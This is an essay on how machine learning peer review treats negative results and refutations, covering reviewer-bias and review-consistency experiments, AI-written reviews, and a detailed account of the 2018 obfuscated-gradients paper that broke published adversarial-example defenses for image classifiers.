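*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. If the AI models have biases of their own, these could affect thousands of papers.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared the weaknesses that people and three language models found in papers. The AI reviews were particularly likely to criticize weak experimental comparisons with baselines, while people complained more about computing costs. For a paper that proposes no method, a comparison with baselines may not make sense. People can also write a preference for such comparisons into the instructions for AI reviewers. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist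 that asks whether a paper clearly outperforms the best competing methods, and for most critiques the answer would be no.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* suggests that language models may be bad at recognizing flawed work because they learn about science from a literature that consists mostly of successes. The idea is still a conjecture, but the paper sensibly proposes testing it by giving an AI reviewer examples of failures and measuring whether it then catches more errors.

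The most direct evidence suggests that reviewers' use of language models has not changed outcomes much. At ICML 2026, organizers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited use. According to the summary in *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), allowing limited use made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. These results are averages over all papers, so they could hide an effect on the small minority that report failures.

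### Opposite results in the same manuscript

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a paper's result by sending reviewers two versions that differ only in that result. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, did this with 75 guest reviewers for a psychology journal that promoted behaviorism, and 67 of them returned reviews. Behaviorists believed in shaping behavior with rewards. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment on whether children who receive prizes for solving puzzles lose interest once the prizes stop.

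The introduction and methods were identical in every version. One group of reviewers saw a graph in which the rewarded children stayed interested, as behaviorists would expect. A second group saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the rewards seemed to do harm. On a scale from 0 to 6, the first group rated the methods 4.2 on average and the second rated them 2.4. Their overall recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, where 2 meant major revisions and 4 meant minor ones. A third group, which saw no results, averaged 3.4. Reviewers were therefore about as favorable without results as with welcome ones, while unwelcome results lowered their recommendations. Papers with mixed results received the lowest recommendations, at 0.5 or 1.4 depending on how the discussion interpreted the results.

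A typing error provided an unplanned test. According to the manuscript, eight children had been divided into threes, which is impossible, and a table listed 12 children. Three of the 12 reviewers who saw welcome results noticed the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome results.

A later experiment in medicine used more reviewers. In 2008 and 2009, researchers randomly gave 238 reviewers for two orthopedics journals one of two versions of a made-up clinical trial, and 210 returned a review. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Of the reviewers who saw the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who saw the other. Reviewers of the positive version also rated the identical methods section higher (8.24 against 7.53) and found fewer of the planted errors (an average of 0.41 against 0.85).

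The two experiments used different kinds of negative result. Mahoney's contradicted something the reviewers believed, so it resembles a critique of a popular technique. The one in the medical experiment is closer to a new method that fails to beat its baseline. In both experiments, reviewers examined the negative version more closely. Close scrutiny is fair in itself, and may mean that the negative papers that get through contain fewer mistakes, but it was unfair to scrutinize the positive version less.

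Other studies suggest smaller effects. Discover magazine describes a later, preregistered psychology experiment with dummy manuscripts and notes that earlier experiments of this kind had generally found larger effects. In medicine, *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between positive and negative results. After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with both no bias and nearly double the odds.

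These numbers are not a reliable guide to NeurIPS, where reviewers have different training, authors can reply to them, and an area chair reads the exchange. The mechanism still seems likely to carry over, since a reviewer in any field who dislikes a conclusion has a reason to look harder for faults. The effect on decisions might even be greater at a machine learning conference. The orthopedics reviewers approved of most papers in both versions, whereas NeurIPS rejects three submissions in four, so a small difference in enthusiasm can decide the outcome.

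### How much of a rejection is chance

Mahoney's reviewers expected their ratings of the methods to correlate at about 0.7 with other reviewers' ratings, but the actual correlation was 0.03. Machine learning researchers have measured disagreement among their own reviewers on a much larger scale, and the results show that it is hard to learn anything from a single rejection.

The program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, selected 170 of 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees review each one. They describe the design in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report both sets of results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

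| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The two committees in 2021 disagreed on fewer papers than the 35.1% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate. Even so, about half of the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers. The disagreements were not all about borderline cases, since for 24 papers each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

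Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the disputed papers why the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the chairs considered the paper borderline. In 45% they thought their own committee was right, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

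Suppose a paper about a broken defense is rejected. Based on the 2021 figures, there is about a one in seven chance that another committee would have accepted it. A single rejection is also almost useless as evidence that reviewers dislike failures. Imagine that reviewers are biased, and accept 15% of papers about failures but 25% of equally good papers about successes. The failure paper then has an 85% chance of rejection, compared with 75% at an unbiased conference, so rejection is likely either way. A study would need roughly 250 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of this size.

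The experiments also can't rule out such a bias, because they measured how often two committees disagree, and two committees with the same bias would agree. For example, if every reviewer rejected every negative result, the committees would never disagree on those papers.

Newer work on ICLR has the same problem. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees from ICLR reviews and found a disagreement rate close to the 23.0% at NeurIPS 2021. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a model to five years of first-round scores. In their simulations, the conference rejected one in eight of the top 10% of papers by quality in 2023, and one in four in 2027. When they reran the simulated 2027 conference with new reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with 32% under random selection. But the model defines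 a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' scores have in common. If most reviewers undervalue refutations, a good refutation counts as a weak paper in the model, and its rejection counts as correct.

Arbuzov and colleagues also looked at papers with a single low review, at least two points below all the others. About three in ten papers that weren't withdrawn had one. The conference accepted 53% of these papers when the low reviewer raised the score and 19% when the reviewer didn't. The records don't show whether the higher score led to acceptance or whether the reviewer raised it because a decision to accept was already forming. Even so, when one reviewer scores a critique well below the others, its acceptance seems to depend a great deal on whether that reviewer can be persuaded.

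Chance also affects which objections a paper faces. Gusev used a language model to list the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. For a typical pair of ICLR 2026 reviews, only 12.0% of the problems in the shorter list also appeared in the other. The overlap rose to 21.3% in 2027. One reviewer may therefore complain that a paper offers no improvement while the others never mention it. Across the two years, the overlap was 4.5 points higher between reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written than between unflagged reviews of the same paper. If AI reviewers do tend to ask for baselines, authors may increasingly get that objection from more than one reviewer.

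### The argument for publishing negative results

In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers rely too much on performance because it is easy to measure. They acknowledge having had some of their own papers rejected for lacking competitive results, but say that this paper is not a vendetta.

Their definition starts from a null hypothesis, the default assumption that an experiment is meant to overturn. They say that in empirical machine learning, the null hypothesis is usually that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. The result is positive if the experiment rejects this hypothesis and negative if it cannot.

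This definition is broader than what NeurIPS means by a negative result, because it also covers experiments too small to detect a real gain. Karl and colleagues narrow it later in the paper by asking for careful experiments, usable code and an analysis of why the method failed.

They distinguish new ideas that don't beat the state of the art from evidence that an accepted method performs worse than people expected. Most attacks and critiques are of the second kind, which they think reviewers already treat better. They cite two famous cases. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues analyzed why recurrent neural networks, which process data in sequence, have trouble learning from events much earlier in the data. That led others to design a network that largely avoided the problem. The discovery of adversarial examples started a field of research on making models more robust.

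Karl and colleagues have three main complaints about the focus on performance. First, they argue that performance is a poor measure of progress. They cite an analysis of Kaggle competitions, where people compete to build the most accurate model for a task. In several of these competitions, the winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation. They also cite a survey that identified 2,212 studies of machine learning for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course. A close review of the 62 most promising studies found no model fit for clinical use. Their second complaint is that researchers have an incentive to propose new methods rather than carefully retest existing ones, because a new method is more likely to be published. Third, they argue that when nobody publishes a failure, other teams waste time and computing power on the same idea.

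They then answer four objections, one of which is that negative results would lower the quality of published research. They concede that the average paper with a performance gain probably has more impact than the average paper without one, and they don't want negative results to make up the majority. But they compare a reviewer who looks only at performance to a model that predicts from a single noisy feature when it could use many.

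A stronger objection is that a failure in one setting has little value because it may come from a bug or badly chosen settings. Karl and colleagues reply that a success may equally come from lucky settings or cherry-picked datasets, and that reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases. They are right about small gains, but it is still harder to show that a method doesn't work than that it does, except when the evidence is a successful attack.

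The other two objections are that reviewers would replace performance with another proxy for quality, and that they would favor some kinds of negative results, such as those on fashionable topics. Karl and colleagues answer that both problems already exist for positive results. That is true, but it only suggests that the problems would be no worse for negative results and doesn't solve them. They also rely heavily on the review process being healthy, which the consistency experiments call into question.

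They partly agree with NeurIPS about surprise. If a new method fails in an obvious and predictable way, they see little point in publishing the failure. They don't list surprise among the criteria for failures of existing methods, where they would have reviewers consider the depth of the analysis and whether the failure endangers important applications. Treating new and existing methods differently seems better, because people may already rely on an existing method.

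Authors can also report failures inside a successful paper. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) compares two papers with the same improvement in performance. The first presents a simple idea that worked and two that didn't. The second combines three ideas without testing which ones matter. Reviewers should prefer the first paper, but the second may look more impressive because it seems to contain three contributions.

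### How selective publication produces false successes

Unpublished failures matter even to readers who only want to know what works. Suppose researchers test 100 new ideas, of which 10 really improve on existing methods. Their tests detect 80% of the ideas that work and wrongly pass 5% of those that don't. On average, 8 of the 10 good ideas and 4.5 of the 90 useless ones will pass. If conferences publish only these 12.5 successes, 36% of what readers see (4.5 / 12.5) is false, even though no one cheated and each useless idea had only a 5% chance of passing.

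Now suppose the baselines are weak because the researchers spend weeks tuning their own method but run the older one with its default settings. A useless idea will then often look like an improvement. If this raises the share of useless ideas that pass to 20%, then 18 useless ideas pass alongside the 8 good ones, and 18 / 26 = 69% of the published successes are false.

In general, if a share *p* of ideas work, tests detect a share *d* of those and wrongly pass a share *w* of the rest, the false share of published successes is

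(1 − *p*)*w* / [(1 − *p*)*w* + *pd*].

The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows for machine learning. If half of all ideas worked, only about 6% of the published successes would be false at the 5% rate. The 36% and 69% are therefore illustrations, not estimates of how much of the literature is wrong.

Published retests can lower the share of false successes. Say independent teams retest every published success with strong baselines, and the tests again pass 80% of the methods that work and 5% of those that don't. In the first case, 6.4 of the 8 good methods pass again, but only about 0.2 of the 4.5 useless ones do. Readers who drop the methods that fail are left with very few false successes.

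| | 5% of useless ideas pass | 20% of useless ideas pass |
|---|---|---|
| True successes published | 8 | 8 |
| False successes published | 4.5 | 18 |
| False share | 36% | 69% |
| False share after careful retests | 3% | 12% |

This works only if conferences publish the failed retests too. If they publish only the successful ones, readers can't tell a method that failed a retest from one that nobody has retested. All 12.5 original successes then stay in the literature, and 36% of them are still false.

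The number and quality of the retests also matter. If teams retest only a fifth of the published successes, the false share falls from 36% to about 32%. If the retests in the second case use the same weak baselines as the original papers, 3.6 useless methods pass again alongside 6.4 good ones, and the false share stays at 36%.

Retests can also be wrong. In the first case, 1.6 good methods fail the retest, so about 27% of the failed retests are wrong. In the second case, where false successes are more common, about 9% are wrong. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask whether a refutation tested the original method fairly, and more reason to trust it in areas where the original tests were weak. Published defenses are probably an example, because their inventors choose which attacks to test them against. An attack paper repeats the test with a stronger attack.

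## The 2018 obfuscated-gradients paper: its attacks, results and award

The best-known retest of published defenses is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which covered nine ICLR papers. It found that seven of the nine defenses looked robust only because standard attacks couldn't find which way to change an image. Its own attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The paper won a best paper award at ICML.

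### How an attacker uses gradients

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each label. The loss is a number that measures how wrong those probabilities are. Training software calculates the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that show how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

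An attacker does the opposite with the pixels. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a small change *δ* to the image that raises the loss as much as possible:

maximize *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier, *L* the loss and *ε* the largest change allowed. For most of the nine defenses, *ε* was 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. No pixel could change by more than that, so the altered image would look the same to a person.

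The usual way to solve this problem is projected gradient descent. In each round, the attacker calculates the slopes for all the pixels, moves each pixel a small distance *α* in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that has gone over the limit:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = trim(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*))).

Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 rounds. An older attack takes one large step instead, which requires less computation but is weaker because the best direction usually changes along the way.

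Gradients save the attacker a lot of work. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 brightness values, and a single calculation gives the slope for each one. Without a gradient, the attacker would have to try changes and see what happened.

A defense can therefore look strong either because it removes adversarial examples or because it leaves them in place but spoils the gradient that attackers follow to find them. In the second case, a standard attack fails and the measured accuracy stays high, so the inventors may believe that the defense works. Researchers already called this gradient masking and knew that it did not provide complete protection. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable. They described three kinds and an attack for each.

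### Shattered gradients and Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step such as rounding. Suppose a defense uses a function *g* to round every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it, to try to erase small adversarial changes. One pixel has the value *x* = 0.42, so the classifier receives 0.4. For simplicity, let the loss be the square of the value the classifier receives, and let the classifier mislabel the image if that value exceeds 0.52. The attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.15.

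By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is

2*g*(*x*) × *g*′(*x*) = 0.8 × 0 = 0.

The derivative *g*′ is zero because a tiny change doesn't affect the rounded value. For example, 0.421 also rounds to 0.4. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, such as 0.45, where it doesn't exist. Projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, so it never moves. But the image is still vulnerable, because 0.56 is within the attacker's limit and rounds to 0.6.

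Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around this with a small piece of pretense. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defense, rounding included. When calculating slopes backward from the loss to the pixels, the attacker treats *g* as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The estimated slope is now 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the attack can proceed. With steps of 0.05 times the slope, it goes like this:

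| Round | Pixel | Classifier receives | Estimated slope | Next pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.6 | Not needed | The classifier is wrong |

Changing the value from 0.46 to 0.51 had no effect, because both round to 0.5. Each BPDA step is only approximately correct, so the attack often needs more iterations than an ordinary one.

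For any defense that cleans up an image without changing it much, so that *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, the rule is

∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*(*v*), evaluated at *v* = *g*(*x*).

The attacker passes the image through the defense and then uses the undefended classifier's gradient at the result. This special case is close to the straight-through estimator, a trick from 2013. BPDA extends the trick to any network layer that the attacker can approximate with a smooth function.

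One of the nine defenses, thermometer encoding, needed the general version. The encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so a ten-level code turns 0.66 into 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 as brightness increases, so it has no useful slope. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced digit *k* of *l* with the ramp min(max(*x* − *k*/*l*, 0), 1), where *x* is the brightness value.

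Using the real defense in the forward pass matters. In the rounding example, an attacker who removed the rounding altogether might stop at 0.53, believing that the classifier was fooled, when the actual defense would round 0.53 back down to 0.5. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and didn't work at all against PixelDefend, another defense.

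### Stochastic gradients and Expectation over Transformation

Some defenses change the image or the network at random each time they run. The gradient then also changes from run to run, so an attacker who calculates it only once may be following noise.

The remedy is to average. Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye and other colleagues had introduced in 2017, looks for an image that fools the classifier on average over the random transformations *t*. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

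∇E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇*f*(*t*(*x*))] ≈ (1/*k*) Σ ∇*f*(*tᵢ*(*x*)),

where the attacker draws *k* transformations *t*₁, …, *tₖ* at random. Suppose five draws give slopes of +3, −2, +4, −1 and +1 for some pixel. An attacker who used only one of them would have a two-in-five chance of moving the pixel the wrong way. Their average is +1, and with more draws the estimate becomes more reliable.

Cihang Xie and colleagues had proposed resizing each image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels and placing it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. Their own strongest attack used a small fixed set of patterns and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible." But an attacker doesn't need to try every pattern. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random samples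 and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Stochastic activation pruning, another of the nine, switches off some of the network's neurons at random. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used a longer attack that combined ten random draws at every step. They also fixed a division by numbers very close to zero, which had been making the gradients explode. They reported 0% accuracy at the usual limit, although they later corrected part of this work.

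### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterization

A defense may also run a long optimization loop to clean the image before classifying it. To find the gradient, the attacker has to multiply the slopes of all the steps in the loop, which can make the gradient too small or too large to be useful. Over 100 steps, the gradient shrinks by a factor of nearly 38,000 if each slope is 0.9 and grows by a factor of almost 14,000 if each is 1.1.

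Reparameterization avoids the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave alone. The attacker writes the image as *x* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is a smooth function and

*g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*) for every *z*.

The attacker can then use the gradient of *f*(*h*(*z*)), which doesn't involve *g*. For example, suppose *g* moves every point in a plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. The attacker can search over angles *z* and let *h*(*z*) = (cos *z*, sin *z*). These points are already on the circle, so *g* doesn't move them.

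Two of the nine defenses, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, work roughly like this, with realistic images in place of the circle. Each uses a generative model, which has learned what normal images look like, to replace a suspicious image with a similar but more normal one. PixelDefend's inventors thought nobody could attack the whole system directly, because the gradients vanish and the calculation takes a lot of computing power. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid this calculation.

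They did use reparameterization on Defense-GAN, and found adversarial examples among the images that its generative model can produce. A perfect version of the defense would have left these images unchanged and misclassified them, but the real version changes them slightly, which is enough to make the attack fail. The team then switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA produced the reported results for both of these defenses, so in practice the three attacks did not match the three problems quite as neatly as the pairing suggests.

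### Results for the nine defenses

All nine papers claimed some robustness against white-box attackers, although these attackers could not know the outcome of any random choices in advance. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits each paper had set. This was essential, because fooling a classifier with larger changes to the image than a paper allowed is often easy and would not have contradicted the paper's claims.

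The table gives accuracy under attack. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet of larger photographs in many more categories. A "maximum" limit caps the change to each pixel, and an "average" limit caps the root-mean-square change over the whole image.

| Defense | Dataset | Limit on the change | Accuracy under attack | Gradient problem |
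|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 maximum | 0% | Shattered |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 average | 0% | Shattered |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 maximum | 5% | Shattered |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 maximum | 0% | Stochastic |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 maximum | 0% | Stochastic |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 maximum | 9% | Vanishing or exploding |
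| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 average | 55% | Vanishing or exploding |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 maximum | 47% | None found |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 maximum | 15% | None found |

The attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, no better than the 10% expected from random guessing. The PixelDefend paper had reported 46%. The attack only partly broke Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy, but this was on MNIST, a much easier dataset than CIFAR-10.

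Xingjun Ma and colleagues had used local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how far an input is from its neighbors, to detect adversarial examples. They told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defense, but they had argued in their paper that the detector was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues evaded it by making adversarial examples that the ordinary classifier mislabeled with high confidence, without taking the detector into account.

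Adversarial training, from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, held up best. It makes the attack part of the training:

minimize over *θ* the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where the maximum is over changes *δ* within the limit,

and *θ* stands for the model's parameters. In practice, the training software attacks its own model with projected gradient descent and then teaches the model to label the resulting images correctly. Athalye and colleagues fooled the trained model a little more than half the time, which did not contradict anything Madry and colleagues had claimed. They also pointed out that other researchers had found the method difficult to use on ImageNet, and that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

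Cascade adversarial training kept only 15% accuracy against perturbations limited to about half the usual size, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. It still counts as having held up because the retest checked whether a paper's claims were true, and its inventors had run a strong attack themselves and reported 16%. Supposedly strong defenses failed if their claims were false.

The table omits the combinations with adversarial training that several of the papers had suggested. The combinations the team tested didn't help much. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training made the model no more robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under BPDA, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The model had been trained against a weaker attack and had not learned to resist BPDA.

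The first version of the preprint reported that seven of eight defenses failed, while the revision reported seven of nine. The added defense, which therefore survived, appears to be cascade adversarial training, which is missing from the first version's reference list.

### Timing and the ICML award

Athalye and colleagues put the paper online in February 2018, after ICLR had made its decisions but before the conference met. The preprint listed most of the defenses as accepted posters. ICLR gave local intrinsic dimensionality an oral presentation but gave adversarial training, the defense that turned out to work best, only a poster.

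In the slides for their award talk, Athalye and colleagues said that most of the defense papers reflected a serious effort and devoted about half their space to evaluation. They thought the problem was the purpose of the evaluations. Researchers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a fixed set of images, but no fixed set can stand in for an attacker who has read the paper. The inventors of a defense should try to break it and report success only if they can't.

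ICML (2018) received 2,473 submissions, accepted 621 and chose the obfuscated-gradients paper as one of two best papers. Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018) dates the announcement to June 28, less than five months after the preprint. The other winner, on the delayed effects of fairness rules, also challenged conventional wisdom.

ICML said the awards honored "some of the most promising research" in the program but gave no specific reasons for either choice. People outside the committee therefore can't tell whether it most admired the broken defenses, the explanation or the new attacks.

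The award is more striking because researchers whose defenses the paper defeated were helping to run the conference. Five of the seven papers that the attack broke had a co-author among ICML's area chairs: Ian Goodfellow, Laurens van der Maaten, Anima Anandkumar, Dawn Song and Sebastian Nowozin. The conference book does not identify the area chair who handled the submission, and conflict-of-interest rules presumably kept these five away from it. Song gave the morning keynote immediately before Carlini's award talk.

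### Replies and objections

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the original claims using the original, weaker attacks, and showed their results to the inventors of the defenses. In their acknowledgments, they thank members of five of the seven teams for discussing their defenses, and Madry for comments on an early draft. Two of the replies appear in footnotes. The local intrinsic dimensionality team said their method was never meant as a defense. The input transformations team thought that one of their transformations, which rebuilds an image out of patches from clean images, might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how the rebuilding worked.

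That second reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. A defense that works while part of it stays secret may still be useful to a company that can keep the secret, but this isn't the white-box robustness that the retest was about.

The slides from the award talk briefly answer some objections, including that obfuscated gradients were "just gradient masking," an idea that researchers already had a name for. Athalye and colleagues replied that if this were so, they would not have found the problem in seven of nine new defenses. This is a weak argument that the phenomenon is new, because people can repeat a known mistake, and the paper itself describes obfuscated gradients as a special case of gradient masking. It is a better argument that the paper was necessary, because the earlier warnings had evidently not been enough for seven research teams and their reviewers to recognize the problem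 in these designs.

Another objection was that some defenses had several parts and the team had broken each part separately. The team conceded this, but replied that a combination of weak defenses is usually weak too, unless there is reason to think the parts make up for each other's weaknesses. They cited an earlier study that had found this. They also admitted that they had not usually tried combining the defenses with adversarial training. The results support their position only for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend.

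The most basic objection was that the 2018 team might have made a mistake. The team agreed that this was possible and pointed to its public code. It had made one. In 2020 Guneet Dhillon, lead author on the stochastic activation pruning paper, published an erratum with Carlini. They reported that the 2018 team's version of the defense had a flaw that made it weaker than the real one, and that the original attack did not work on a correct version. A different attack using BPDA still reduced the accuracy almost to zero.

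The conclusion held, but the published evidence for one of the six complete breaks was wrong for two years, even though the attackers were experienced. Disputes of this kind can still end well, as this one did when the defense's inventor and one of its attackers corrected the record together.

### What the paper offered besides broken defenses

ICML gave no reasons, so any explanation of why the paper did so well is interpretation. Athalye and colleagues saw it as more than a list of failures. In a second talk at the conference, they estimated that the attacks made up about half of the paper, and they spent the talk on the other half, which is about how to evaluate a defense.

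The paper's diagnosis is probably its most valuable part. It traced the failures of seven defenses to a common cause, obfuscated gradients, which gave readers a reason to doubt defenses they had never seen if those defenses, for example, rounded their inputs or depended on randomness. Seven separate attack papers would have shown only that the seven defenses failed. This is the kind of change in how people approach a problem that NeurIPS now asks of papers with the Negative Results label.

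The paper lists warning signs of obfuscated gradients that anyone can check for without inventing a new attack. Each sign is a result that should be impossible, or almost impossible, if the attack is working properly. In the table below, a black-box attacker is one who can't see inside the model.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack does better than one with many steps. | More steps should only help, so the longer attack has probably got stuck. |
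| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. | The white-box attacker knows everything the other does, and more. |
| An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. | Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image entirely. |
| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. | A useful gradient should be a better guide than chance. |
| Raising the limit doesn't raise the attack success rate. | Every change that was allowed before is still allowed. |

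Reviewers could have used these signs to spot a problem with thermometer encoding from the defense paper's own results. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples borrowed from another model, a black-box attack that should have been weaker. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs may not catch every case of masking.

Their advice on evaluation is similarly practical. They wanted inventors to state exactly what an attacker may know and do, to make claims specific enough to test, and to try an adaptive attack on the finished defense. They also recommended a stricter way to combine several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. A paper that reports the accuracy under its best single attack would say 50%. But a real attacker can choose the better attack for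 each image, and the accuracy is then 0%. In symbols, with *f*(*a*(*x*)) equal to 1 if the classifier is right about image *x* under attack *a* and 0 if it is wrong, inventors should report

meanₓ minₐ *f*(*a*(*x*)) and not minₐ meanₓ *f*(*a*(*x*)).

The attacks were also reusable. BPDA and Expectation over Transformation work on whole classes of defenses, and the team released code for all of its attacks and for its own version of every defense. ICML's accept grades now require that others be able to build on a paper. Designers of later defenses could build on this one by testing their work against its attacks before submitting it.

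The choice of sample may have mattered as much as any of this. Athalye and colleagues took all nine papers of a certain kind from a single conference, ICLR, so their result was a failure rate. If they had picked seven defenses from the whole literature, readers could have suspected them of choosing easy targets. The paper lists three ICLR defenses that it left out, two because they came with mathematical guarantees and one because it claimed only black-box security. The slides give a total of 13 defense papers, one more than the nine tested and three left out. Nine papers from one year are a small sample, though seven failures out of nine would be hard to dismiss as bad luck.

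The paper was constructive because it also reported the defenses that survived. Readers learned that adversarial training had withstood the strongest attacks available, which gave them a starting point for further work.

The paper's strength was in using largely existing techniques to explain a pattern that nine teams and their reviewers had not pointed out. Expectation over Transformation was already published, BPDA grew out of an existing trick, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that much of their advice repeated earlier work. A reviewer who judged originality by counting new methods might have given the paper an ordinary score. NeurIPS and ICML now tell reviewers to credit new insight into existing methods, which is closer to what the paper offered.

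Athalye and colleagues ended their award talk by asking for more papers that re-evaluate defenses, arguing that the inventors can do only so much evaluation themselves. One attendee, Abel (2018), summarized the talk in *ICML 2018 Notes* and made a similar plea for reinforcement learning in a list of takeaways from the conference. Abel wanted more papers that analyze existing techniques in depth instead of introducing algorithms that do better on benchmarks, but did not connect this to the talk.

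Such papers take a lot of work to write. Only four of the nine defenses had complete source code available when Athalye and colleagues did the work, so they had to rebuild the others, and the mistake with stochastic activation pruning shows how easily a rebuilt defense can be wrong. They also had unusual expertise, since Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. A doctoral student who breaks one defense with a clever attack has done useful work, but can't offer reviewers nearly as much as this paper did.

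## Attacks on published defenses since 2018 and where they appeared

Few later attack papers offered reviewers as much as the obfuscated-gradients paper. Comparing where they appeared gives some idea of how much a paper needs, besides a broken defense, to be accepted.

### Ten detectors and thirteen defenses

In 2017, a year before that paper, Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, showing that an attacker could fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. Their paper appeared at a workshop on AI and security, a smaller venue than a conference's main track. Slides from a later talk, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the ten defenses as mainly unpublished, so breaking them contradicted few claims that conference reviewers had accepted.

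"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Almost no researchers tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The team still weakened all thirteen defenses, and left most of the defended models no more accurate under attack than an undefended model.

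One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to make gradients hard to use. In each layer of the network, it keeps the *k* largest values and replaces the rest with zero. Suppose *k* is 2 and a layer holds the values 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.10. The next layer receives 0.90, 0.70, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.71, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.71 and 0 instead. Jumps like this make the gradient a poor guide for an attack, which is the problem the 2018 paper had warned about. For cases where gradients are hard to use, Tramèr and colleagues suggest search methods that rely only on changes in the model's output.

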